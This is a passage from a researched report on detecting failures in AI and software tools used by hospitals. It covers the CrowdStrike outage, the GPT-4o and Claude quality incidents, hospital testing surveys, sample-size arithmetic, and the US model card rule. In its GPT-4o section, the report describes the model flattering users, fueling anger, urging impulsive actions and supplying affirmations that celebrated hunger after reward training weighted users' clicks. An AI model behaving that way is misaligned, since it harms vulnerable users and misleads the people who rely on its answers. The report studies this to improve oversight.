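CrowdStrike called the study "junk science" in a statement quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* (2025). It objected that the researchers had not confirmed with the hospitals that the systems ran Windows, had Falcon installed or had gone down. It also objected that they had not accounted for an unrelated outage of Microsoft's Azure cloud service, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CrowdStrike crash disrupted digital services at 750+ US hospitals*.

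These objections cast more doubt on the figure of 759 than on the finding that many hospitals failed together. The record connections averaged 6 outages a day in the two weeks before the update and had 128 on July 19. If outages were independent and continued at the earlier rate, there would be more than 12 on only about one day in 100, so a shared cause is almost certain. However, this comparison can't rule out a second shared cause on the same day.

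The address scans are less convincing because Tully and colleagues give no count for a normal day, and a threshold of two standard deviations would flag some hospitals by chance in every round of scanning. But the scans did not reliably detect services that run in the cloud or behind firewalls, so the researchers may also have missed some disruptions.

The study did not measure harm to patients. On the day of the faulty update, hospitals told the American Hospital Association that procedures had been delayed or cancelled and patients diverted elsewhere, though some hospitals noticed little or nothing. The update also disrupted hospitals indirectly by taking down suppliers and local emergency call centers, so a hospital could be affected without being a CrowdStrike customer.

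Afterwards, CrowdStrike added a check that stops Falcon from reading past the end of the list and began testing every pattern file individually. New files now go to the company's own machines first, then to customers who volunteer for early delivery, then to everyone else. Customers can also delay or refuse the files. In CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec*, Meyers described the change as "treating the content updates as code."

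### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The update made the model sycophantic. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, ChatGPT supplied them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

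The problem came from how OpenAI trained the update. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with other changes that had each looked beneficial alone. In its early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

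Giving more weight to users' clicks can make a flattering answer score higher than an honest one. In an invented example, the main signal gives the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while users' clicks give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.58. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer does, by 0.70 to 0.65. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

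About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of that first account. OpenAI did not say how many of them received sycophantic replies.

The update had passed most of its tests. It generally did well on OpenAI's standard test questions, and people seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems.

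Before release, expert testers talk to each new model at length, and some of them said the updated model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between this impression and the favorable numbers, and it released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The warning was vague, though. The testers had not named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. A company that held back every update on such grounds would probably hold back some good ones.

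The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) attributes the rollback to users' complaints. OpenAI watched user feedback and internal signals over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the damage quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

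OpenAI had not announced the update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle. An office whose staff relied on ChatGPT would have had no particular reason to recheck its answers that Friday. The company promised to announce even subtle changes in future, to test for sycophancy before release, and to block releases over concerns about behavior even when the numbers look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. Willison (2025), who had found OpenAI's first account "relatively thin", compared the second to a good postmortem of an outage.

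### The faults in Claude's answers

In August 2025, some answers from Anthropic's models got worse because of faults in the systems that ran them, although the models themselves did not change. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | August 5 | Worse answers from Claude Sonnet 4 | From September 4, everywhere by September 18 |
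| Wrong settings on some servers | August 25 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, errors in code | By September 2 |
| A hidden bug in a compiler, which translates programs for the chips | August 25–26 | The likeliest next word sometimes dropped out | September 4–12 |

The third fault was the hardest to diagnose. A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word (or part of a word) and choosing among the most likely. To save time, Anthropic's system found those candidates with an approximate method, which returned the wrong ones under some settings. A workaround from December 2024 hid the problem until August, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. After that, the same question could get a good answer once and a bad one the next time.

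The first fault initially sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers misrouted many more. The share reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) also reported. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

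The faults had much less effect on customers who reached the same model through another company's platform. On Amazon's platform, the first fault never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's it affected fewer than one in 200,000. The second and third faults did not reach those platforms. Two institutions that use the same model therefore won't necessarily experience all the same faults if different systems run it for them.

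Users began reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic found the reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback and did not start investigating until late in the month. In *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it find the faults. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the company admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

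Anthropic's regular evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final answer may miss it. The overlapping faults were also harder to diagnose because each produced different symptoms on different systems, and the reports seemed to contradict one another. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change.

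Privacy rules slowed the work further. Anthropic restricts its engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not see the bad answers they needed to reproduce. Hospitals would presumably want these restrictions, since their requests may contain patient records. But the restrictions would also make a vendor rely more on hospitals to notice bad answers and send in examples.

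Anthropic then built more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also added a pre-release check for unexpected characters, replaced the approximate method with an exact one, and promised better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy.

### Claude Code in 2026

A later incident shows that answers can also get worse when neither the model nor the servers are faulty. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traced a month of complaints to three changes in the company's products.

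On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to make it faster. On March 26, to save users money, it began deleting old reasoning when they returned to a session after more than an hour. The deletion was meant to happen once, but a bug repeated it at every later turn, so Claude no longer had the reasoning behind its earlier choices. On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction that limited final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more detail. Weeks of testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one measure. Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three changes by April 20.

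The lower reasoning setting was a deliberate trade-off that Anthropic had explained to users inside the product. Most users kept the default even after the company made the setting easier to see. Hospitals may likewise keep a default alert threshold.

Customers who connected their own software directly to the models were not affected by any of the three problems. Those who used the products once again had to persuade Anthropic that something was wrong. The company began investigating in early March, but at first it could not reproduce the problems through its staff's own use or its evaluations. Some employees were using a different build of Claude Code from the public one, and an unrelated experiment hid the deletion bug in most sessions. Anthropic has since promised to have more staff use the public build, to run broad evaluations on every change to Claude Code's instructions, and to release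 changes gradually if they might make the model less capable.

### Why lower quality is harder to notice than a crash

The CrowdStrike fault was the quickest to recognize, although it was among the slowest to clear up.

| | CrowdStrike | GPT-4o | Claude 2025, first fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| From release to the start of withdrawal or repair | 78 minutes | 4 days | 30 days |
| From then until the repair had reached nearly everyone | 10 days | About 1 day | Up to 14 days |

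Part of the difference comes from the share of requests a fault affects. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of test questions right, and a fault lowers this to 60% for the requests it affects. If it affects 0.8% of requests, overall accuracy falls by 0.16 percentage points. A 1,000-question test has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so it could not reliably detect that drop. The vendor would need about 250,000 questions for the drop to equal two standard errors. If the fault affects 16% of requests, about 600 questions are enough, but only if the vendor tests the affected system during the worst hours.

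Users are not much better placed to notice the problem. If each request has an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, someone who sends 50 requests has a 33% chance of at least one bad result, which they could easily dismiss as bad luck. In the real incident, follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so fewer people were affected, but they had whole conversations go badly while their colleagues noticed nothing. In a hospital, one clinician might report that the tool had become useless while ten others disagreed, and all of them could be describing their own experience accurately.

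The GPT-4o update was different because it reached every user. A larger sample would not have helped OpenAI, since the people in its A/B test liked the new version. OpenAI lacked a measure that got worse when the model became more flattering. An update to a note-writing tool could cause the same problem if it made notes cleaner by leaving out uncertainties. Clinicians might rate the notes higher, and a hospital that tracked only their ratings would conclude that the update had helped.

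### Staged release, version pinning and rollback

In a staged release, a vendor sends a change to a small group first and widens the group if nothing goes wrong. With version pinning, a customer stays on one version until it chooses to move. Rollback means restoring the previous version after a problem appears. None of the three would have handled every incident well.

| | CrowdStrike | GPT-4o | Claude 2025 |
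|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Very likely to have confined the crash to the first group | Little help without a test for sycophancy | Might have caught the stray characters, but probably not misrouting at 0.8% |
| Version pinning | Would have helped only if it covered the pattern files | Would have kept the old behavior | Little help, since the models had not changed |
| Rollback | Stopped new crashes but could not reach crashed machines | Worked in about a day | Worked once engineers knew which change to reverse |

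A staged release can reveal a problem only if the vendor measures the right things during it. OpenAI's A/B test was in effect a first stage, and its results made the release look safer than it was. Rare faults also take time to appear. If an update spoils one clinical note in 1,000 and the first group of hospitals writes 500 notes a day, they will produce one bad note every two days on average, and someone still has to recognize it.

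Hospitals that volunteer for early updates may be large centers with their own technical staff, so their results may not carry over to small hospitals. A vendor would learn more from a first group that included both large and small hospitals, although the small ones may be the least able to cope if the update goes wrong.

A vendor can roll back a change before it understands the fault. Anthropic reversed the suspected compiler change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, even though its engineers could not reproduce the problem in that model. But rollback doesn't undo decisions people have already made based on bad answers, and it only works if the system can still receive the old version. Representative Eric Swalwell told the U.S. House hearing that after the security company Symantec caused similar crashes in 2007, it built a way for machines to return to a working state automatically.

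Pinning protects customers only from changes in the part they have pinned. CrowdStrike's customers could already stay one or two versions behind on the Falcon program, but the pattern files reached them anyway. Only machines running a version older than the February release were safe. Likewise, pinning a language model would not protect a customer from a new system prompt, a lower reasoning setting or a fault in the vendor's servers.

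Where pinning does work, a hospital's own tests stay relevant because it can test a new version before its clinicians start using it. Pinning also spreads out the dates on which customers upgrade, so a new fault is less likely to reach all of them in the same week. But old faults persist, as they do at hospitals still running version 1 of Epic's sepsis model. Meyers similarly warned Congress that customers who delay the pattern files go without the latest information on security threats.

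Vendors also have more versions to maintain. CrowdStrike had to prepare its repair for every Windows version of Falcon since February. If a vendor doesn't repair older versions, a pinned customer has to choose between a known fault and a new version it has not tested.

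## What hospitals check and what they can detect

A hospital has to test the model on its own patients to catch a bad update or a flaw that was there from the start. Most US hospitals with predictive models report some testing, but there is little survey data on how well they do it. An ordinary hospital also has too few cases to detect a moderate loss of accuracy quickly.

### How many hospitals test

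Most national figures come from the American Hospital Association's yearly technology survey. In *Health Affairs*, Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues analyzed 2,425 hospitals' answers from 2023. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% tested accuracy on local data and 44% tested for bias (McDill, 2025, *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy*). About 79% of the hospitals that used models had some from their health record vendor, and 24% had no other source (Fierce Healthcare, *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*).

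*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a federal analysis of the following year, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI integrated with their record software. Of those, 80% got at least some of it from their record vendor. The table shows how many of the hospitals using predictive AI tested their models on local data.

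| Type of check, 2024 | All or most models | Some or few models | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Performance after launch | 58% | 20% | 18% |

By subtraction, only 3% to 5% of hospitals said they tested none of their models. Many more didn't know, even though the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's technology. The 61% in Nong's study probably leaves out hospitals that tested only a few models, because it is close to the 63% that reported in 2023 testing all or most of their models for accuracy.

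Everson and colleagues found that, in the 2024 survey, 47% of hospitals with predictive models did all three checks on most or all of their models, and 33% did not do any of the checks on most of their models.

In the 2025 survey, 69% of hospitals used predictive AI, counting tools outside the record software, and 74% of those hospitals had models from their record vendor. But Richwine and colleagues, who analyzed the survey, did not report how many hospitals tested the models. The American Hospital Association (2026) now asks about the testing of predictive and generative tools separately. It also asks hospitals what share of their tools they have information on, covering how the tools were developed and tested.

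Hospitals that answer "yes" in these surveys may have run very different checks. A hospital that compared the first Epic sepsis model's predictions with its own billing codes could truthfully report that it had tested the model's accuracy, even though the test would have missed the model's main flaw.

The survey also accepts tests on data from the whole health system. At Mass General Brigham, the two small rural hospitals contributed only 102 of the 5,832 sepsis cases in the test of version 2. Both could report that their system had tested the model, but a serious problem at either one would barely have changed the overall result.

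### Testing varies with resources

Hospitals that belong to a larger system are much more likely to check their models. Chang and colleagues report these shares of hospitals that checked all or most of their models in 2024. Critical access hospitals are very small and mostly far from any other hospital.

| Hospitals using predictive AI | Accuracy | Bias | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
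| Part of a system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Critical access | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Not critical access | 74% | 60% | 61% |
| Epic's record software | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Other record software | 52% | 45% | 49% |

The gap in accuracy testing between independent and system hospitals grew from 22 percentage points in 2023 to 35 in 2024. About three-quarters of the change came from more testing at system hospitals, and the rest from less testing at independent ones.

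Epic's customers test more than other hospitals do, which is somewhat reassuring for the most widely shared models. But large systems are also more likely to use Epic, so the comparison by vendor is not independent of the comparison by size. Nong's team found that hospitals that build some of their own models test more often, probably because building and testing models require the same skills. A hospital that buys all its models from its vendor may have nobody who can test them.

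Nong and colleagues suggested other reasons for not testing, including cost, a lack of financial incentives and a belief that testing isn't required, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*.

### A monitoring program, step by step

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, which develops standards with health systems and technology companies, published joint guidance for hospitals titled *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. They recommend that hospitals check a tool more often the closer it is to decisions about patients, and discuss before signing the contract who will monitor it. They set no numerical limits and no rule for switching a tool off, so each hospital has to work these out itself.

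A careful program begins with a **silent trial**, in which the model scores real patients but clinicians don't see the scores. In Mass General Brigham's silent trial of version 2, the team first checked 35 randomly chosen patient records to confirm that its database queries identified sepsis correctly. It then calculated the model's accuracy for each week of the trial to look for drift.

The hospital uses the trial's results to choose a local threshold. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* compares three ways to set one: catching at least 80% of cases, making at least 15% of alerts correct, or finding the best balance between missed cases and false alarms. The third gave the threshold of 9. At that threshold, the model would have flagged about 250 encounters a day across the nine hospitals, about 29 of them with sepsis. Whether that many alerts is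 acceptable depends on how many patients the staff can check.

After launch, the hospital tracks inputs, alerts and outcomes. Inputs and alerts are available the same day. If a laboratory renames a test and the model stops receiving the results, the hospital can detect the problem at once by counting missing values. Outcomes matter more but arrive later, because some patients stay for weeks and somebody has to determine who had sepsis.

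Alert counts are more useful when the hospital divides them by the number of patients. Before the pandemic, the average hospital in the 24-hospital study had about 423 patients and 40 alerts a day. If patients trigger alerts independently and staff investigate any day more than three standard deviations above the average, the limit is about 58 alerts.

In the third week after the first COVID-19 case, the average hospital had 43 alerts, well under that limit. But it had only 286 patients, and that many patients would normally have produced 27 alerts, which puts the limit at about 42. Tracking alerts per patient would have given a warning that week, while the total count stayed just under its limit for at least another week. In practice, the limits would need to be wider, because a patient who triggers an alert today is likely to trigger one tomorrow.

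The last step is a **rule for switching the alerts off**, which the hospital should write before anything goes wrong. Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in 2020 after nurses complained, and a hospital with less attentive staff might have taken longer. The rule could require a pause when alerts per patient stay above the limit for three days, and an urgent check when the alerts stop unexpectedly. It should also name someone who can decide at night and specify how staff will look for sepsis while the alerts are off.

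The limits have to suit the hospital's size. At a hospital that averages 40 alerts a day, a day with no alerts almost certainly means a fault. At one that averages two, about one day in seven has none by chance, so staff would need to see about three days in a row without alerts before concluding that there is a fault.

Some hospitals limit how much monitoring they need by adopting tools slowly. In September 2026, Memorial Health in Savannah, Georgia, was holding off on 50 of Epic's AI features and planning to introduce them gradually with clinical oversight (Diaz, 2026, *Memorial Health holds off on 50 Epic AI features*).

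### Epic's evaluation tool

In May 2024, Epic released seismometer, a free tool for testing AI models. Epic said it automates collecting and matching the data, the slowest part of testing (Axios, *Epic releases first open-source tool to test, monitor AI models*, 2024). Anyone can download the tool, including hospitals that use other vendors' software.

Epic's *Getting Started* guide has hospitals prepare two tables. One lists the patient, time, score and inputs for every prediction. The other lists events, such as treatments and diagnoses, with their times. The software matches the two, so a hospital can see, for example, that a patient's score rose at 8:15 and the patient met a definition of sepsis at 10:36. Staff can rerun the analysis as new data arrive and compare groups of patients.

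Hospitals still need expertise to use the tool. They have to set up the data collection, and the analysis runs in a programming notebook designed for data scientists. Epic also expects the model's developer to supply much of the configuration, including the definition of the outcome. The guide's sample data include two definitions of sepsis, and comparing results under both would be a sensible precaution against a poorly chosen one.

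### How many cases it takes

Suppose a sepsis model has always caught 60% of cases and its sensitivity drops to 50%. The number of cases a hospital needs to detect a drop from *p*₀ to *p*₁ is approximately

(1.96√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)))² / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% (in a two-sided test), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of this size. Here the formula gives (1.96 × 0.49 + 0.84 × 0.50)² / 0.01, or about 190 cases. The table compares a hospital that has 30 sepsis cases a month with 100 such hospitals that combine their data.

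| Sensitivity falls from 60% to | Cases needed | One hospital | 100 hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 760 | 25 months | 8 days |
| 50% | 190 | Over 6 months | 2 days |
| 40% | 47 | 7 weeks | Half a day |

These times cover only the collection of cases, and the hospitals would also have to wait for outcomes. Small hospitals would take much longer. The two rural hospitals at Mass General Brigham each had about nine sepsis cases a month, so either would need about 20 months to detect a drop to 50%.

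By the time one hospital has seen 190 cases, the model will have missed about 19 more than it would have at its old sensitivity. If 100 hospitals each wait for their own evidence, the model will miss about 1,900 additional cases. If they pool their data, it will miss about 19 additional cases in total before the evidence is sufficient, plus those it misses while the hospitals wait for outcomes.

The estimate of 190 cases is optimistic, because the hospital would have to know the old sensitivity exactly. If it has to estimate that sensitivity from past patients, it needs about 390 cases from before the drop and 390 from after.

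Frequent checking also raises the risk of false alarms. A hospital that runs a separate test each month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The hospital can use a stricter limit, but then it needs more cases to detect a real problem.

### What pooling can hide

Pooling works best when the model gets worse everywhere. Suppose sensitivity falls from 60% to 20% at only five of the 100 hospitals, perhaps because they switched to the same new laboratory system. Pooled sensitivity then falls only to 58%. Detecting that drop takes about 4,700 cases, or almost seven weeks of data from all 100 hospitals. Each of the five could detect its own much larger drop with about 12 cases, in less than two weeks.

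If a vendor's update makes the model better at large hospitals and worse at small ones, the model's average performance across hospitals may also stay the same.

The pool therefore has to keep each hospital's results separate as well as combining them. Comparing 100 hospitals produces about five false alarms if each comparison has a 5% false-alarm rate. Dividing that rate by 100 makes even one false alarm unlikely, but the five failing hospitals would then need about 30 cases each, or a month of data. That is still faster than waiting for a detectable change in the combined average. Comparing the hospitals would also reveal what the five have in common, which none of them could find out alone.

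A pool is useful only if its members measure the same thing. If one hospital counts sepsis from billing codes and another uses Sepsis-3, a difference in their results may come from the definitions rather than the model. Different alert thresholds cause the same problem, so members would do better to share the model's scores than its alerts.

### When a useful alert spoils its own measurement

If an alert leads to treatment that prevents the outcome, the alert will look like a false alarm in the hospital's records. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate without extra treatment, and the model flags 200 patients, including 60 of those 100. If staff see the alerts and prevent deterioration in half of those 60, 30 correct alerts will look like false alarms.

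| | Alerts hidden | Alerts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 100 | 70 |
| Of those, flagged by the model | 60 | 30 |
| Measured sensitivity | 60% | 43% |
| Measured positive predictive value | 30% | 15% |

The model is equally good in both columns. But a hospital that tracks only the model's measured sensitivity would conclude that the model had failed, and might switch off an alert that prevented 30 deteriorations. If treatment always worked, measured sensitivity would be zero. Retraining on the new records could do further harm, because the model would learn that patients like those 30 are at low risk.

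The total number of deteriorations helps to distinguish the two explanations. It falls from 100 to 70 when the alerts work, but would not fall just because the model had stopped recognizing sick patients. A milder winter or a new treatment could also reduce it, so a drop suggests that the alerts work but doesn't prove it.

The error can also go the other way. For example, alerts from version 2 of the sepsis model could prompt clinicians to order the culture and antibiotics that define a case.

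A silent trial avoids both problems, but only until the alerts go live. After that, the most reliable method is to withhold alerts from a small random group of patients and measure the model's accuracy on them. A hospital could reasonably object to this if it already has good evidence that the alerts save lives. The method is also slow for a single hospital. If a hospital with 30 cases a month withholds alerts from 10% of patients, it will need more than five years to collect 190 cases. A hundred hospitals of that size could collect them in about 19 days by pooling their data.

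### Checking general-purpose tools

A hospital can check a chatbot or note-writing tool by rerunning a fixed set of test cases after each update. *Hidden failure modes of large language models in healthcare-associated infection surveillance* used 70 invented cases to test whether GPT-5.1 Thinking, an older OpenAI model, could apply official definitions of hospital infections. Accuracy was 78.6% (about 15 errors) with one prompt and 95.7% (three errors) with a prompt that held the model to the surveillance rules. Changing the prompt may therefore matter as much as changing the model, and either is a reason to repeat the test. Invented cases are tidier than real records, though, so a good score on them is not enough to show that the tool works in practice.

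A hospital can also have clinicians compare a random sample of AI-written notes with the conversation or chart, and count made-up statements and omissions separately. If 1.5% of sentences normally contain a made-up statement, detecting a rise to 3% takes about 650 sentences, or perhaps 30 to 40 notes. The hospital would need more than that because errors tend to cluster in the same notes. Clinicians could manage this much reading every month or two, but the hospital has to know which notes AI helped to write.

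The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gives staff two general-purpose chat tools that they may use with patient information, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. In a January memo, the VA Office of Inspector General (2026), the department's independent watchdog, warned that the VA's health system had no formal way to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI.

The VA Office of Inspector General published its full report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), in June. Inspectors found 135 prompts that staff had shared with colleagues. Of these, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing notes and 17 for summaries. The department could not measure how widely staff used the tools for patient care, and it could not find the resulting notes later.

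The inspectors also searched the safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. This is not evidence that the tools were safe, because the system had no category for AI and a safety manager might record a wrong medication without knowing that a chatbot had written the note. The report identifies no patient harmed by the tools, but the department had no reliable way to find one.

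The inspectors cited a study of AI-written clinical notes that found an invention rate of 1.5% and an omission rate of 3.5%. The researchers judged 44% of the inventions and 17% of the omissions to be major. By those figures, major omissions are almost as common as major inventions (0.6% compared with 0.7%), so a check for false statements alone would miss nearly half of the major errors.

The department was testing a separate tool that listens to visits and drafts notes. It classed that tool as "high-impact", which required testing before use and continued monitoring. It did not apply these requirements to the chat tools, although staff used the chat tools for much the same task. The department's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines, but the inspectors rejected the comparison because the chat tools write new text instead of finding existing pages.

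One leader told the inspectors that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level." There is a case for that, since federal policy tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to AI, and a clinician who knows the patient is well placed to correct a draft. But individual clinicians can't see that colleagues at other hospitals keep correcting the same mistake.

The department agreed to review its safeguards, with a target date of April 2027. It accepted the recommendation to define permitted clinical uses, but only "in principle". It also plans to add an AI category to the reporting system. The category will help only when staff realize AI was involved, so labeling AI-written notes would be at least as valuable.

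### Who should do the monitoring

The argument for leaving monitoring to each hospital is that only the hospital knows how its staff use a tool and what happens to its patients. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (2026) extends this argument to general-purpose models, arguing that one general test is not sufficient just because a model can do many tasks. Aneesh Chopra, president of the health technology company CareJourney, similarly said that providers should remain accountable for outcomes whether or not AI informed them, as quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic plans to launch AI validation software for healthcare organizations*.

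But the sample sizes above are a serious objection to relying on hospitals alone. An independent hospital can count its alerts and notice missing data within a day, but however skilled its staff are, it has too few patients to measure a moderate drop in sensitivity soon enough to be useful.

A vendor can get data from many hospitals, knows when it has changed the model, and can send out a repair. It also has a commercial reason to choose measures that make its model look good. Epic's original figures for its sepsis model show that a vendor's definition can poorly suit hospitals' needs even if nobody intends to mislead them. The Joint Commission and the coalition recommend a channel through which vendors tell hospitals about updates and hospitals report problems. The channel is useful, but it leaves the vendor to decide whether 20 complaints from 20 hospitals are one problem.

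An independent registry could make that judgment instead. The two organizations want hospitals to report AI safety events confidentially to an independent body that removes the hospital's name and shares the lessons. In 2025 they described the coalition's Health AI Registry as upcoming. Confidentiality should encourage hospitals to report, but a registry that doesn't record which hospitals are affected can't check what they have in common. It could keep the names private and publish only the findings.

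A registry of incidents also differs from the pool of 100 hospitals described above because it includes only the failures that someone noticed and doesn't show how many patients the model scored correctly. To measure sensitivity, a registry needs every score and every outcome, or at least a random sample of them. The four-system test of Epic's version 2 model collected that kind of data, but it was a research study rather than a permanent service.

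In June 2026 the Joint Commission began offering hospitals a voluntary certificate in the responsible use of AI. It covers a hospital's governance and monitoring but does not certify any product, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey was the first system to earn it, Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026) reported in August. Certification could improve monitoring at each participating hospital, but it doesn't combine data across hospitals.

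The best arrangement is probably for hospitals to monitor their own inputs and alerts and send scores and outcomes to a shared registry. The registry would compare sites, and vendors would announce changes and fix the problems the registry finds. The main obstacle is cost. Small hospitals would benefit most from pooled data but are the least able to prepare it, and their few cases would add little to the pool. Unless someone else pays to prepare their data, a voluntary registry will mostly contain large hospital systems and could easily miss a failure that occurs only at small hospitals.

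## What vendors must disclose: the US model card rule and its repeal

A hospital that tests a vendor's model still needs facts that only the vendor has, such as which patients' data the model was trained on. In January 2025, a US rule began requiring vendors of certified health record software to supply many of these facts for their predictive tools. The government finalized the repeal of that requirement in October 2026, effective December 28.

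The rule came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which runs a certification program for health software. The program is voluntary for vendors, but hospitals rely on certified software to join some Medicare programs, and more than 96% of hospitals use it, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

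The rule, known as HTI-1, took effect on March 11, 2024, and vendors had to comply from December 31, 2024 (JD Supra, *Understanding ONC’s Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*). From January 1, 2025, they also had to keep the information up to date (Ropes & Gray, *HHS ONC Finalizes Rule with New Requirements for Use of AI*, 2023).

### The 31 source attributes

ONC called the required facts **source attributes**, and a tool's full set became known as its AI model card. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) explains the certification criterion, which sorted the attributes for predictive tools into nine groups.

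| Group | Attributes | What the vendor had to describe |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 4 | Who developed the tool, who paid for it, what it produces and what type of output that is |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients, users and role in the decision |
| Cautions | 2 | Uses to avoid, known risks and limits |
| Development data | 4 | Which patients the data included, which personal characteristics were inputs, how representative the data were and how relevant to the place of use |
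| Fairness in development | 2 | Steps to make the output fair and to reduce bias |
| External validation | 4 | Where the test took place, who ran it, on which patients and how |
| Results | 5 | Accuracy and fairness on data from the original source and from elsewhere, and studies of the effect on patients |
| Monitoring | 4 | How accuracy and fairness are checked over time, and results on local data |
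| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates the tool and corrects problems |

Vendors also had to analyze and reduce the risks of these tools and publicly disclose how they did so, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). They did not have to publish the model cards, only show them in the software to a limited group of users at each customer.

The rule set no minimum accuracy and did not specify which measures a vendor should report. It also did not require independent testing or external validation. A vendor without external results, or without results on local data, could mark those attributes as unavailable.

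The rule applied only to certified software, as DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) notes, so many tools fell outside it. It covered any predictive tool that a vendor supplied as part of its certified product, even if another company had developed the tool, according to ONC's *Decision support interventions*. But if a hospital bought a sepsis score from a separate company and connected it to its records, the rule did not entitle the hospital to a model card. ONC had proposed that record software should at least show when another company's attributes were missing. Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2* reported that ONC never finalized this proposal.

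### What a card could show about the Epic Sepsis Model

Many hospitals were still running version 1 of Epic's sepsis model when the rule became binding. The table compares what researchers eventually learned about version 1 with the minimum that the rule required Epic to disclose, though Epic was free to disclose more.

| Fact about version 1 | Did the rule require it? |
|---|---|
| Epic trained it on patients from three organizations in 2013–2015 | Partly. The vendor had to say which patients it included and how relevant they were |
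| Billing codes defined sepsis in the training data | Not explicitly. "Risk of sepsis" might have been a sufficient description of the output |
| Antibiotic orders raised the score | No. The vendor had to list only certain inputs, such as race, age, sex and social circumstances |
| AUROC was 0.76 to 0.83 by Epic's method | Yes, or some other measure of accuracy |
| AUROC was 0.63 in the 2021 Michigan test | Only if Epic chose to report it as an external result |
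| Alerts often came after clinicians had acted | No |
| Sensitivity at the hospital reading the card | No. The vendor could mark local results as unavailable |

The card could therefore have omitted the model's training label and its use of antibiotic orders, the two facts that best explain its poor performance. Epic could also have truthfully reported its original accuracy range, because the rule did not specify which scores a test should count.

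A good hospital committee might still have learned something useful from the model card. If a card in 2025 listed training data from 2013 to 2015, the committee would have known that the data included no patients with COVID-19. If the card listed no external validation, the committee would have had a reason to run its own test or ask the vendor for one.

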